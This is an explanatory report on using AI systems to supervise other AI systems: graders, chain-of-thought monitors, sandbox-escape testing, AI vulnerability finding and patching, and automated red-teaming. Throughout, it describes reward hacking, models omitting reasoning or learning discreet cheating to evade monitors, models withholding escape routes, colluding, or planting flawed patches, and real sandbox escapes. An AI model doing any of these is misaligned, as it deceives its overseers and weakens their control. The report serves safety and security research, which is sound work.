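# AI systems as supervisors of other AI systems: finding security holes, generating adversarial inputs and assessing threats

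## What it means for one AI to supervise another

AI developers increasingly use one AI system to check, test or report on another. The *supervised model* is the system under examination, which its developer may be training, testing before release or already using for real work. The *supervisor* is another AI system that examines the supervised model's outputs, records or internal workings and reports to the people in charge. Those people, usually staff at the company that builds the model, use the reports to decide whether to change the training, hold back a release or withdraw a permission. The supervisor can be a smaller or older model, a model of about the same ability, or a second copy of the supervised model. The *capability gap* is how much more able the supervised model is than its supervisor at the task in question, and many of the doubts about the arrangement depend on how large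 this gap is.

The main worry behind AI supervision is *misalignment*, a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. In Google DeepMind's plan for handling severe risks, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model whose confident answers pass human review although the model knows they are wrong. They see no fundamental barrier that would limit AI to human ability and conclude that human overseers alone will not be enough for sufficiently powerful systems.

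### A login bug, from task to transcript

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic (the company that makes the Claude models), uses the example of a website that lets users log in when they leave the password box empty. This is a *vulnerability*, a flaw that lets someone do what the software's owner meant to prevent. The change that removes it is a *patch*.

Suppose the website's owner gives the job to an AI. The *model* is a large neural network that takes in text and produces text. To fix anything, it needs software that lets it open and edit files, run commands and see the results. The model and this software together are called an *agent*. Developers normally test an agent in a *sandbox*, a closed-off computing environment meant to keep its mistakes from affecting the real website. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called the *chain of thought*,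 before they act. The *transcript* is the record of what the agent read, wrote, reasoned and did.

A *grader*, which is a program or model that scores the work, then judges whether the patch is good. Anthropic's example has several graders. Automated tests submit an empty password and a missing one and require the site to reject both. Scanning tools look for common coding errors, another check looks for a blocked login in the security log, and a language model scores the quality of the code against written criteria. Graders made of ordinary code are fast, cheap to run and repeatable, but they check only the conditions that somebody thought to write down. A model handles open-ended work better, but its scores vary from run to run, and people have to calibrate it against their own judgment.

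Graders matter so much because of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training process makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Training depends only on the score. An agent could write a patch that rejects only the two passwords in the tests and still admits anyone who types a single space. The patch would pass the tests, and training would reinforce the trick even though the security hole remained. Getting a high score from the grader without doing the intended task is called *reward hacking*. Graders can also mark good solutions as failures. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

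In the login case, a supervisor would need to read the patch and the transcript, notice that the fix covers only the tested cases, and tell the website's owner. A model-based grader is therefore one kind of supervisor, whose verdict is a number that is used directly in training.

### Karnofsky's "AI checks and balances"

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, described a general version of the idea, which he called "AI checks and balances", in a long August 2022 essay on the Alignment Forum about how a company might align very powerful AI if it arrived soon. He drew on conversations with Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Carl Shulman, who had worked on the problem for years. *Response to Holden's alignment plan*, a critic's summary, describes the larger plan as using human supervision to train models to be honest, to leave work that people can review, to stop when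 told to, and to pursue their supervisor's goals. Checks and balances are meant to make this human supervision more feasible.

*High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Karnofsky's shorter account for general readers on his blog Cold Takes, explains the difficulty with an analogy from Cotra. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. Some candidates really want to help, some only want to please, and some are after the money, and the child can't tell them apart by interviewing them. But the child might get the candidates to criticize one another and then need only check some basic facts, which could work even if no candidate is trustworthy alone.

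He proposed four uses. One is to flag deception during training, by having a supervisor look for evidence that an answer people would rate highly misleads them. Another is to generate *adversarial inputs*, meaning inputs chosen because they make a model misbehave, so that developers can find failures early and train the model to behave well on those inputs.

A supervisor could also find and patch exploitable holes in software before a misaligned model uses them to gain resources or power. Karnofsky points out that the most worrying vulnerabilities are probably those that are much easier for an AI system to notice than for a person, and that an AI searching for vulnerabilities is most likely to find these.

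The remaining use is auditing and *threat assessment*, which means judging whether, where and how badly an AI system or its training could go wrong. For this, the Cold Takes essay suggests randomized audits of behavior, critiques of other models' plans, and studies of a model's internal workings written so that people can follow the evidence.

Karnofsky also lists ways the scheme could fail: people may be unable to settle disagreements between AI systems, the systems may collude, and methods that work at first may stop working late in development, when models are far more capable. He hopes the scheme will work but can't estimate the odds.

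### Why the supervisor need not be the stronger model

The best-known argument that a supervisor need not be more capable than the system it watches is that a fault can be easier to check than to avoid. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI that writes legal contracts several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify one, but if another AI points to a few lines and explains what is wrong, a person can judge the complaint quickly. They compare this to the distinction in computer science between problems that are easy to solve and problems whose solutions are easy to verify.

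The contract example involves two jobs, though: judging a flaw that somebody has already pointed out, and finding it among thousands of pages. The argument is much stronger for judging, which is easy, than for finding, which is hard. In the DeepMind proposal, the finder is typically a copy of the model that wrote the text. A weaker finder has one advantage, since it needs to find only one bad clause while the writer must get every clause right. Shah and colleagues cite some evidence that this kind of criticism helps. In a 2024 study by McAleese and colleagues, people with AI critics caught more bugs in model-written code than people without them. But no AI had tried to hide those bugs, so the study is only limited evidence of how a weak critic would do against a stronger model that hides its mistakes.

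The argument fails when the fault can't be found in just a few lines, for instance when each clause of the contract is sound but forty of them interact to cause harm. It also fails when the checker lacks the knowledge to recognize the fault. A person watching AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, can see the whole board and still have no idea whether a move is good.

A supervisor can also make up for lower ability with more time and computing power. The agent has a bug to fix and a budget to fix it in, while the supervisor can spend an hour on one suspicious line. The Cold Takes essay describes "slow but deep" systems that consider hundreds of possibilities for a single line of code, and teams of limited systems that together achieve much more than any one member. The simplest way to spend extra computing power is to look again. If a supervisor notices a given problem with probability *p* on each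 look, and the looks are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* looks succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* at 30% and eight looks, that comes to about 94%. False alarms accumulate by the same formula, so a supervisor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless work on each look will flag almost 8% of it after eight. The formula also assumes that the looks are independent, which is optimistic. A supervisor that misses a problem through inattention may catch it on the next look, but one that doesn't understand the attack will miss it on all eight.

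A supervisor has a different kind of advantage when it can access the supervised model's internal states, which an outside observer of the model's behavior can't see. The most practical way to do this at present is to read the model's chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's reasoning for misbehavior can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. In the login example, the reasoning might state plainly that only two passwords matter for the tests. This advantage shrinks when the written reasoning leaves things out. *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, a Transformer magazine article on automated safety research, recounts how Anthropic caught Claude 3.7 Sonnet omitting key information that it had used to produce its answers. A supervisor could in principle examine the network's own activity as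 well, but Shah and colleagues judged in 2025 that the science of interpreting that activity was too young to support such uses.

Finally, a supervisor that closely resembles the supervised model may notice the same opportunities for deception. If an agent spots a gap between the tests and the task, a copy of it given the same files would probably spot the gap too. Karnofsky argues that deceiving such an auditor is more like deceiving a copy of oneself, which may be harder for training to produce than deceiving a person.

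A copy of a model can add something as a supervisor, even with the same knowledge as the original, because it has a different job. The magazine Transformer reports that users of Claude Opus 4.5 have found glaring problems that the model failed to flag in its work but identified at once when asked about them directly. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research, told the magazine that reinforcement learning discourages a model from pointing out problems in its own work because doing so reduces its reward. A supervisor can instead be trained to point out problems in the work it reviews.

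Karnofsky argues that a model with unintended aims might not report a security hole that could be useful later. A model rewarded only for revealing security holes would score very poorly if it withheld them, and it would gain even less by withholding them if several such models competed to find what the others missed.

A supervisor's resemblance to the model it supervises doesn't help when the problem lies in something neither copy understands, or when the supervised model acts on information the supervisor never receives. The resemblance also decreases if the developer keeps training the supervised model but not the supervisor.

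### Supervision for training and supervision for testing

Developers can use a supervisor's verdicts to train the supervised model, giving it less reward whenever the supervisor objects, or they can keep the verdicts out of training and use them only to learn what the model does. A supervisor can be trustworthy in one of these roles and misleading in the other, even with the same instructions.

A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose an honest attempt at a task succeeds 60% of the time and earns a reward of 1 when it does. Cheating always passes the tests and earns the same reward, unless the supervisor flags it, in which case it earns nothing. If the supervisor flags 90% of clumsy cheating and 20% of discreet cheating, the average reward is 0.6 for honest work, 0.1 for clumsy cheating and 0.8 for discreet cheating. Training then removes the clumsy cheating, as the developer hoped, but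 it also reinforces discreet cheating if the model ever happens to try it, so the supervisor raises fewer alerts while the cheating continues.

More generally, and leaving false alarms aside, honesty pays best only if

*d* > 1 − *h*,

where *h* is the success rate of honest work and *d* is the supervisor's detection rate on the best-hidden cheating that the model can learn. At a 60% success rate the supervisor has to catch more than 40% of it. On a task so hard that honest work succeeds one time in twenty, it has to catch more than 95%. So the supervisor must be most reliable on the hardest tasks, where a weaker model is likely to be least reliable.

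This is why Shah and colleagues caution against using a model's monitor as a training signal, which may teach the model to hide the bad behavior and keep doing it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, raise a related concern about written reasoning, which they consider a promising but possibly fragile place to look for misbehavior. They ask developers to weigh how training decisions might affect it.

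Keeping the roles apart takes care in practice. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines how OpenAI accidentally exposed the chain of thought to graders during some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models. OpenAI argued from its evidence that this had not damaged its ability to monitor the models' reasoning, and the reviewer mostly agreed. This is reassuring about one accident, but it doesn't justify training against the reasoning on purpose, since deliberate and sustained training could apply much more pressure.

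Developers also can't keep every supervisor out of training. A verdict that never affects training does not by itself improve the model, and the DeepMind plan relies on AI critics to provide a better training signal than unaided people could. The sensible arrangement is to use some supervisors for training and hold others back, giving the held-back ones evidence that the training process never sees. This protection is only partial. Karnofsky notes that shutting down models that look unsafe is also a form of selection, so a developer who keeps retraining until no supervisor objects may end up with a model that only appears safe.

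### More work than people can read

Transformer reported that by late 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were already using language models to monitor chains of thought, interpret the inner workings of other models and spot attempted misuse. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* lists chain-of-thought monitoring and code review by AI agents among the company's layers of defense, alongside safety training and behavioral testing.

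The pressing reason to have AI systems supervise other AI systems is the volume of work to review. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade publication, reports that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents covered tens of millions of agent runs in five months. Even ten million would be roughly 66,000 a day. A reviewer who needed ten minutes for each would get through 48 in an eight-hour shift, so the company would need about 1,400 reviewers working every day of the week. The monitor narrowed the runs to about 1,000 conversations with moderate-severity alerts, which the company passed to its safety and security teams. Many of these conversations came from OpenAI's own deliberate attempts to provoke misbehavior.

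## Finding and patching security holes

Code, like transcripts, is produced faster than people can read it. But a supervisor's findings are easier to check when it searches code for vulnerabilities than when it reads transcripts, because anyone who doubts its report can usually run the program and see whether it fails.

### The developer's systems and everyone else's

In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky (2022) wants AI systems to search for security holes in both the AI developer's own infrastructure and outside software. The developer's infrastructure includes the sandboxes that hold its models, the machines that train them, and the passwords and digital keys that give access to both. A misaligned model that found a hole there could tamper with its own training or escape the company's control. An escaped model, or one released by a less careful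 company, could also break into outside software to gain resources.

Closing a security hole limits the damage a misaligned model can do and leaves fewer chances for reward hacking during training. Karnofsky also expects it to make attempts to misbehave rarer, since a model that understands its situation may try only when it expects to get away with it.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company searches its own systems for security holes. In July 2026, Anthropic had disclosed three incidents in which Claude models, running without their usual cyber safeguards in an outside company's test environment, gained access to real computer systems. A misconfiguration had given the models internet access. Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. Even a correctly configured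 environment can fail, as OpenAI had found when its models escaped a sealed sandbox through a previously unknown flaw.

Anthropic had been using its models to probe its sandboxes since it developed Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at finding vulnerabilities. After the incidents, it also had unreleased models try to escape its virtualization software, which divides one physical computer into several isolated ones, so that engineers could patch any holes the models found. Automated monitors then reviewed transcripts of recent internal tests. They found no case of a model breaking out of the company's sandbox to reach something it shouldn't, but they did find various misconfigurations that models had used, none of which compromised anything outside.

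Anthropic now asks outside testers to run a similar check before an evaluation. The model under test first reads the sandbox's configuration and looks for mistakes. It then tries to get out, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. During the attempt it has no internet connection and is under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. There is no capability gap, because the model searching for a way out is the one the sandbox has to contain. The weakness is that the model could claim to have found nothing in order to keep an escape route for later.

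### How the search works

The AI Cyber Challenge offers the best public view of the whole process. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the two-year competition, which ended in August 2025. Seven teams built systems that combined large language models with older security tools, and in the final these systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviews the code of all seven systems and the organizers' records.

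Most of the systems began by reading code and marking suspicious places. They combined models with static analysis tools, which examine code without running it, and lists of functions that programmers often misuse. Two teams took weighted votes among several tools and models to decide which suspected flaws to investigate. Models are much better at spotting flaws when they know where to look. Of the 22 planted flaws that the AI systems found and ordinary automated testing missed, 15 were in challenges that pointed to a recent change in the code.

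To confirm a suspected security hole, the system has to produce a *proof*, an input that makes the program crash or otherwise misbehave. The traditional method is *fuzzing*, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds the software huge numbers of altered inputs and checks for crashes. But random alterations rarely produce a valid PDF file or satisfy a condition buried in the code. A language model can read the code, work out what the input has to look like and write a script that generates it. If the model gets close but fails, the fuzzer can continue from its attempt.

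Failing to find a proof is only weak evidence that the code is safe, although finding one is strong evidence of a flaw. In the final, one flaw crashed its program only on the second run, so systems that ran each input once discarded valid proofs. Detecting another flaw required a crash detector that only one team handled successfully. A proof also doesn't show how serious a flaw is, so somebody has to judge that separately.

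Next the system removes duplicates, usually by comparing where in the code each crash happened. If it merges crashes that have different causes, it can miss real flaws. One program in the final had the same kind of flaw at five places in one large function, and systems that compared the crashes too coarsely treated them as one. When a system merges too little, the software's maintainers get repeated reports of the same flaw. One team's system generated over 1,200 proofs of a single flaw before it ran out of resources and crashed.

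To patch a security hole, four of the seven teams used one component to diagnose the cause and another to write the fix. The winner, Team Atlanta, ran eight different patching agents. Every system tested its patches before submitting them, and most used the error messages from failed patches to try again.

The large AI companies have built similar tools. Google has Big Sleep, which searches for flaws, and CodeMender, which writes fixes. OpenAI's Aardvark, later renamed Codex Security, does both. It tries to trigger a suspected flaw in a sandbox before reporting it.

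### Results of the AI Cyber Challenge

The organizers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, imitating old bugs, so that no model could have seen the answers in its training data. A patch earned up to six points and a proof up to two, and inaccurate submissions lowered the score. The organizers also tested each patch against the proofs of all the teams, so a patch that stopped only its own team's proof would fail.

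According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. At the semifinal a year earlier, teams found 37% and patched 25%. DARPA describes the final's patching rate as 68% of the flaws identified, but 43 is 68% of all the planted flaws and about 80% of the 54 found.

The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these flaws and 11 patches, while Zhang and colleagues, working later from the full database, counted 25 flaws and 12 patches. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the teams found 83 more flaws in widely used software during DARPA's paid follow-up for the finalists, which ended in March 2026.

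DARPA's most quoted figure is a cost of about $152 per task, which it compared with bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws) of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison favors the AI systems, because $152 is not the cost of fixing a flaw. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a successful task as a proof, a patch, a verdict on somebody else's bug report, or a bundle linking these together, so one flaw could account for several tasks in each of the seven systems. Computing and language models cost $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that the teams patched. A single system would cost less, because the seven teams were duplicating one another's work.

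The results reflect the quality of the engineering more than the limits of AI ability. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary fuzzing, under good laboratory conditions, could find 34 of the 63 planted flaws, including three quarters of those in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. Two of the top three systems stopped working partway through the final. A system that reliably applied the basic techniques would have placed in the top three.

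### Patches that pass the tests and are wrong

A good patch has to stop the attack, preserve the program's normal behavior and add no new vulnerability. The usual checks are to rerun the proof-of-concept exploit, run the project's own tests and scan the new code. Patches that pass the first two checks are wrong surprisingly often.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often patches that pass automatic checks are still wrong. They gave two simple patching agents, both using the older model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a correct proof of every planted flaw. Anthropic's general coding agent, Claude Code, produced patches that passed all the automatic checks for 53 flaws, but two people independently reviewed them by hand and found that 20 (38%) were wrong. A small agent specialized in security did slightly worse, with 26 of 57 (46%) wrong.

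Rerunning the proof misses patches that leave the underlying flaw in place. Some of the agents' patches stopped the crash where it appeared without fixing its cause. When a program could loop forever, an agent would often just cap the number of repetitions. Other patches blocked one path to the flaw but left another open.

The project's tests miss defects in behavior they don't cover. A patch to an image library removed the crash but gave pictures the wrong colors at their edges. Another patch removed a line that released memory, so the program slowly leaked it, and neither the proof nor the tests could reveal this new defect.

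The finalists' own patches were mostly better than this, but the teams varied widely. Team Atlanta got 84% of its patches right, and Trail of Bits, the runner-up, got 79%. Two other teams got 32% and 23%. Shellphish, which fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting, got every patch right, although Zhang and colleagues attribute that partly to strict filtering and to which flaws it happened to patch.

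Other research finds the same gap. *CodeMechanic* (2026) presents an automatic patching tool and reports a manual review of the tool's 51 patches that defeated the original proof. A third matched the developers' fix, apart from harmless extra checks. Another third blocked the reported problem but fell short of the developers' fix, and the rest broke the program's intended behavior. *SoK: Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2025) reports that the tool VulnFix passed 96% of its automatic tests, partly by adding conditions that made the dangerous line unreachable. Such patches can still hold off an attacker while somebody writes a proper one.

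*PatchBench* (2026) tests patches more strictly. It starts from the input that originally demonstrated the flaw and has a fuzzer generate many variants of it. It keeps the variants that crash the vulnerable program but not the version that the developers fixed, and a program with a candidate patch must not crash on any of them. This catches patches that block one input but not similar ones. It also runs harmless inputs, to catch patches that create new problems, and every unit test that the developers' version passes. Because the method needs an existing correct patch for comparison, it can measure how good an agent is but can't be used on a newly discovered flaw. A fuzzer can still generate variants in that case, but there is no known good version to show how the program should behave on them.

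Scanning a patch for new vulnerabilities is an even weaker check. *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (2025) used several static analysis tools to count the vulnerabilities that AI-written fixes introduced. It warns that its counts are conservative because each tool detects only the kinds of flaws it was built to recognize. The study kept a warning only when most of the tools agreed, but its researchers found some relevant warnings in a sample of those they had discarded.

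That leaves people. The manual review in the study by Zhang and colleagues took two person-weeks, for patches to at most 63 flaws.

### Mythos Preview and the backlog

In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) launched Project Glasswing, which gave companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft early access to its Mythos Preview model so that they could search important software for security holes before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic claimed that models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

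In the first results from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), around 50 partners found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which it rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had by then checked 1,752 of these serious ones. They confirmed that 90.6% of those they checked were real, but only 62.4% were both real and serious. The model was good at telling real flaws from false alarms but noticeably worse at rating severity, and it overrated nearly a third of the real flaws.

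Fixing flaws went much more slowly than finding them. By May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, partly because they usually have 90 days before details become public. Anthropic also suspected that it had missed some unannounced fixes. But many open-source maintainers are volunteers whom low-quality AI-generated bug reports had already overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

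Six months later, patches still lagged far behind disclosures. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 flaws disclosed to 680 open-source projects by November 2, and knew of patches for 629 of them, about 12%. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, reports that only 217 of the 37,966 findings in Anthropic's ledger were marked as fixed, about 0.6%. Since September, the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

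*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives 217 as the number of flaws Glasswing got fixed. That number is too low, since the dashboard listed almost three times as many a week earlier, and the count excludes flaws that partners fixed in their own products. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports over 9,300 patches in total by October, but also about 135,000 flaws, nearly all of which came from partners. Even by this most favorable count, about 7% of the flaws were fixed, unless many of the patches closed several flaws at once.

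VulnCheck also questions the quality of the findings. The ledger lists about 1,654 as duplicates, and Anthropic has withdrawn another 419. The maintainers of curl, a data transfer tool used in many other programs, rejected 19 of 34 published reports because they did not describe vulnerabilities. Those reports came from a free scanning service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers, so they don't contradict the 90% accuracy that the outside reviewers measured. They do show how much accuracy drops when nobody checks the reports before maintainers receive them.

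The backlog mostly affects outside software, since a company that finds a hole in its own sandbox doesn't have to persuade a volunteer to fix it. Businesses using Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for scanning one's own code, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to businesses fixing their own code. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a similar impression of Anthropic's internal work, but gives no figure for how many of those issues an AI system found.

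### Estimating what nobody has found

Defenders can roughly estimate how many flaws are left by using two independent finders and a method that ecologists use to count fish in a lake. They can't tell from the number of findings alone.

Suppose finder A reports 40 flaws in a program, finder B reports 30, and 20 appear on both lists. B caught 20 of A's 40, which is half. If B's chance of catching a flaw has nothing to do with whether A caught it, then B probably caught about half of all the flaws in the program. B caught 30, so there should be about 60. In general, when the finders report *a* and *b* flaws with *m* in common, the estimated total is

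*N* ≈ *a* × *b* / *m*.

The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different flaws, so about 10 remain unseen.

This estimate can be wrong because it assumes that the two systems find flaws independently. Flaws that are easy for one AI system tend to be easy for another, and two systems trained on similar data will struggle with the same ones. Suppose the program really has 100 flaws, 40 easy and 60 hard. A finds 32 of the easy ones (80%) and 8 of the hard ones, and B finds 24 of the easy ones (60%) and 6 of the hard ones. As before, their totals are 40 and 30, and their lists share 20 flaws on average (19.2 easy and 0.8 hard). The defender therefore calculates that 10 flaws remain, when the true number is 50.

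The size of the error depends on how closely the finders' strengths match. If *p* and *q* are their average detection rates, and *C* is the covariance of those rates across flaws (positive when the same flaws are easy for both), the estimate comes out near

*N* / (1 + *C*/(*pq*)).

In the example, *p* is 0.4, *q* is 0.3 and *C* is 0.08, so 100 flaws give an estimate of 60. Flaws that neither finder could ever catch are worse, because any number of them could exist without changing the estimate.

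The estimate can also be too high. This happens if the two finders overlap too little because they specialize in different kinds of flaw, or if the defender misses some duplicates. If the defender had recognized only 15 of the 20 shared flaws, the estimate would have been 80.

Shared blind spots seem to be the bigger worry, though. In the AI Cyber Challenge, all seven teams missed the same nine planted flaws, even though their systems were quite different. Zhang and colleagues traced two of these misses to code that transforms its input by encryption or similar arithmetic, which language models kept getting wrong. Several others were in a PDF program where one shallow flaw hung the software every time, which kept the teams from reaching the flaws behind it. No team tried patching the shallow flaw during its search to get past it.

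A stronger model can also find many vulnerabilities that earlier ones missed. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may well have searched harder the second time, so the models' abilities may not explain the whole difference. Still, two copies of the older model would probably have largely agreed with each other while missing most of what the newer one found. This is a bad sign for any plan that relies on a supervisor a generation behind the model it has to contain.

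Planting known flaws, as DARPA's organizers did, lets evaluators measure a detection rate without assuming that two finders are independent. But the rate applies only to flaws that resemble the planted ones.

### Finders and fixers with something to hide

Karnofsky argues that having AI systems search for vulnerabilities would have some value even if the systems were dishonest. He expects that systems rewarded for finding and patching holes would reveal at least some real ones, even while coordinating with other systems to hide the most important ones.

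This seems right, but how much it helps depends on the software. Say a program has 60 flaws, and a colluding finder reports 57 and keeps back three. If the program is a web browser, fixing the 57 helps the public a lot, because ordinary criminals can no longer use them to break in. If it is the developer's sandbox and the remaining three are ways out, the developer has gained very little protection against the model it was worried about. We can't settle this from the Glasswing numbers, because they include no finder with a known reason to hold anything back.

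Developers can also use planted flaws to check whether a model is withholding flaws it finds. Suppose a model catches 90% of ordinary flaws, and developers plant ten that would be especially useful for escaping. If the model were honest and equally skilled at finding these, it would report five or fewer only about once in 600 trials. Such a result would justify further investigation, although the model might simply be bad at finding that kind of flaw. The test also requires that the model can't tell planted flaws from real ones, since otherwise a dishonest model would report the planted ones and withhold the rest.

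Some defenses work even against flaws that nobody has reported. Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, which makes many escape routes less useful, whether or not anyone knows about them. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that Anthropic applied this idea more broadly by having Claude search 25 open-source projects for code that outsiders could reach unnecessarily, for instance before logging in. After Anthropic sent its results to OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote access, the maintainers put about 20% of the code out of reach of anyone who hadn't logged in. A flaw in that code is now much harder to exploit, even if an AI system found it long ago and didn't report it.

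Karnofsky also claims that AI systems could propose security improvements that look like clearly good ideas but open new holes for the systems to exploit. He is describing the case that worries him most, where AI systems are far more capable than their supervisors.

People have already tried to plant backdoors in open-source software. Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025) describes how a contributor calling himself Jia Tan tried to slip one into XZ Utils, a tool included in several versions of the Linux operating system. Open-source projects had long assumed that contributors meant well.

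The evidence on patch testing makes the claim more plausible, even for models that are not far more capable than their supervisors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wasn't trying to deceive anyone, yet a large share of its wrong patches passed a rebuild, a rerun of the proof and the functional tests. A model that was trying to deceive its supervisors could choose its errors. This would be harder than those percentages suggest, because a deliberate hole has to go unnoticed now and still be usable later. Human reviewers also caught the wrong patches that the automatic checks let through, though nobody knows how many they missed. The final also included a backdoor that its makers had disguised, and no system produced a valid patch for it, although the simple agents easily handled several backdoors that were obviously labelled.

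A partial answer is to let the most capable model find flaws but not fix them. People can check an untrusted model's proof of a flaw by running it, and a false proof does little harm, whereas an untrusted patch goes into the software. Once they had a proof, the two simple agents that Zhang and colleagues tested together wrote correct patches for 36 of the 63 planted flaws, using a model that was already old. So a weaker and better-understood model could do a good part of the patching. The other 27 flaws would need a person or a stronger model, and their fixes are likely to be the long and complicated ones. Four teams in the final produced one-line patches, which a reviewer can be fairly sure about, but one team scored with a patch of over 300 lines.

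### The same skill in an attacker's hands

Proving that a flaw exists is also the first step in an attack. A model that can patch the world's software can also break into it, and so can anyone who steals the model or its list of findings. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic predicted that many other developers would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards. The company said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, anyone else had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release.

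Anthropic has responded by limiting access through three tiers, introduced in October 2026 and described in CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Defenders can apply for help with tasks such as analyzing malicious software. Only organizations can get permission to run simulated attacks. A small group that tests systems like power grids and flight control gets the fewest restrictions, after joint vetting by Anthropic and the US government. This system complicates supervision, because testing a model's full hacking ability means running it without the usual safeguards. Anthropic's outside testers were doing this when Claude models got into real systems.

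For software that other people maintain, security depends heavily on whether defenders or attackers find the flaws first. If both have equally good models, defenders can win by searching before release and patching quickly, because each flaw they remove leaves attackers one fewer to find. A defender that finds flaws and doesn't fix them gains much less, because the next capable model will find many of the same ones. The harm so far looks small. VulnCheck tracked 442 entries from Anthropic's work in the public catalog of vulnerabilities, and knew of only two that attackers had used. But most of Anthropic's findings aren't public yet, and EconoTimes reports that from January 2027 the company plans to give maintainers 30 days, down from 90, before it publishes the details of serious flaws. That should push maintainers to patch faster, but it will also give attackers the details of any serious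 flaw that is still open after 30 days.

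## Generating inputs that make another model misbehave

A supervisor trying to make a language model misbehave needs a way to tell when it has succeeded. Crashing a program can prove that it has a vulnerability, but a language model doesn't crash when it gives dangerous instructions or sends a file to the wrong person. Usually a second model decides whether the behavior was bad, and its mistakes affect the results.

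### An attacker, a target and a judge

*Red-teaming* means searching for inputs or situations in which a system fails. The supervisor, called the *attacker*, writes an input. The supervised model, called the *target*, responds, and a grader called the *judge* scores how bad the response is. Either the attacker reads the score and changes its approach, or training on the score makes it more likely to write high-scoring inputs.

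People did this work first and still do much of it. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's early efforts with models of up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). Of the kinds of model tested, only those trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback became harder to attack successfully as they grew.

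In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated both the attacks and the judging of replies. The target was a chatbot built on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, the attacker was Gopher with a different prompt, and the judge was a much smaller version of Gopher trained to recognize offensive replies. They had the attacker continue a list of questions to ask someone until it had generated half a million different ones. They hadn't asked for provocative questions, but 3.7% of them (18,444) drew an offensive reply.

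They then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, with the judge's score as the reward. The most successful version drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". Asking the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it worked well, so training reinforced that question. A developer who used this attacker would mostly find the same weakness repeatedly.

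### Why attackers repeat themselves

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, attribute the attacker's repetitive inputs to its reward. Once the attacker has found a few inputs that work, training makes those inputs more likely, and the reward is no higher for an equally effective input that the attacker hasn't tried.

More recent attackers also produce less varied attacks as they train. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker and a target against each other in three runs. The attacks' success rate kept rising, but by the end they were 61% to 63% as varied as the untrained attacker's.

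An attacker model's attacks can lose variety even when the target isn't learning to refuse them. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) compared a fixed target with one that was learning to refuse, and the attacks narrowed sooner against the fixed target. After 12 updates to the attacker, they had about 50% of their original variety, compared with 89% when the target was also learning. Attacks that resembled earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than attacks that resembled earlier failures, so an attacker rewarded only for success drifts toward what has already worked. Tava ran each condition only once, with fairly small models, so the exact numbers may not hold up.

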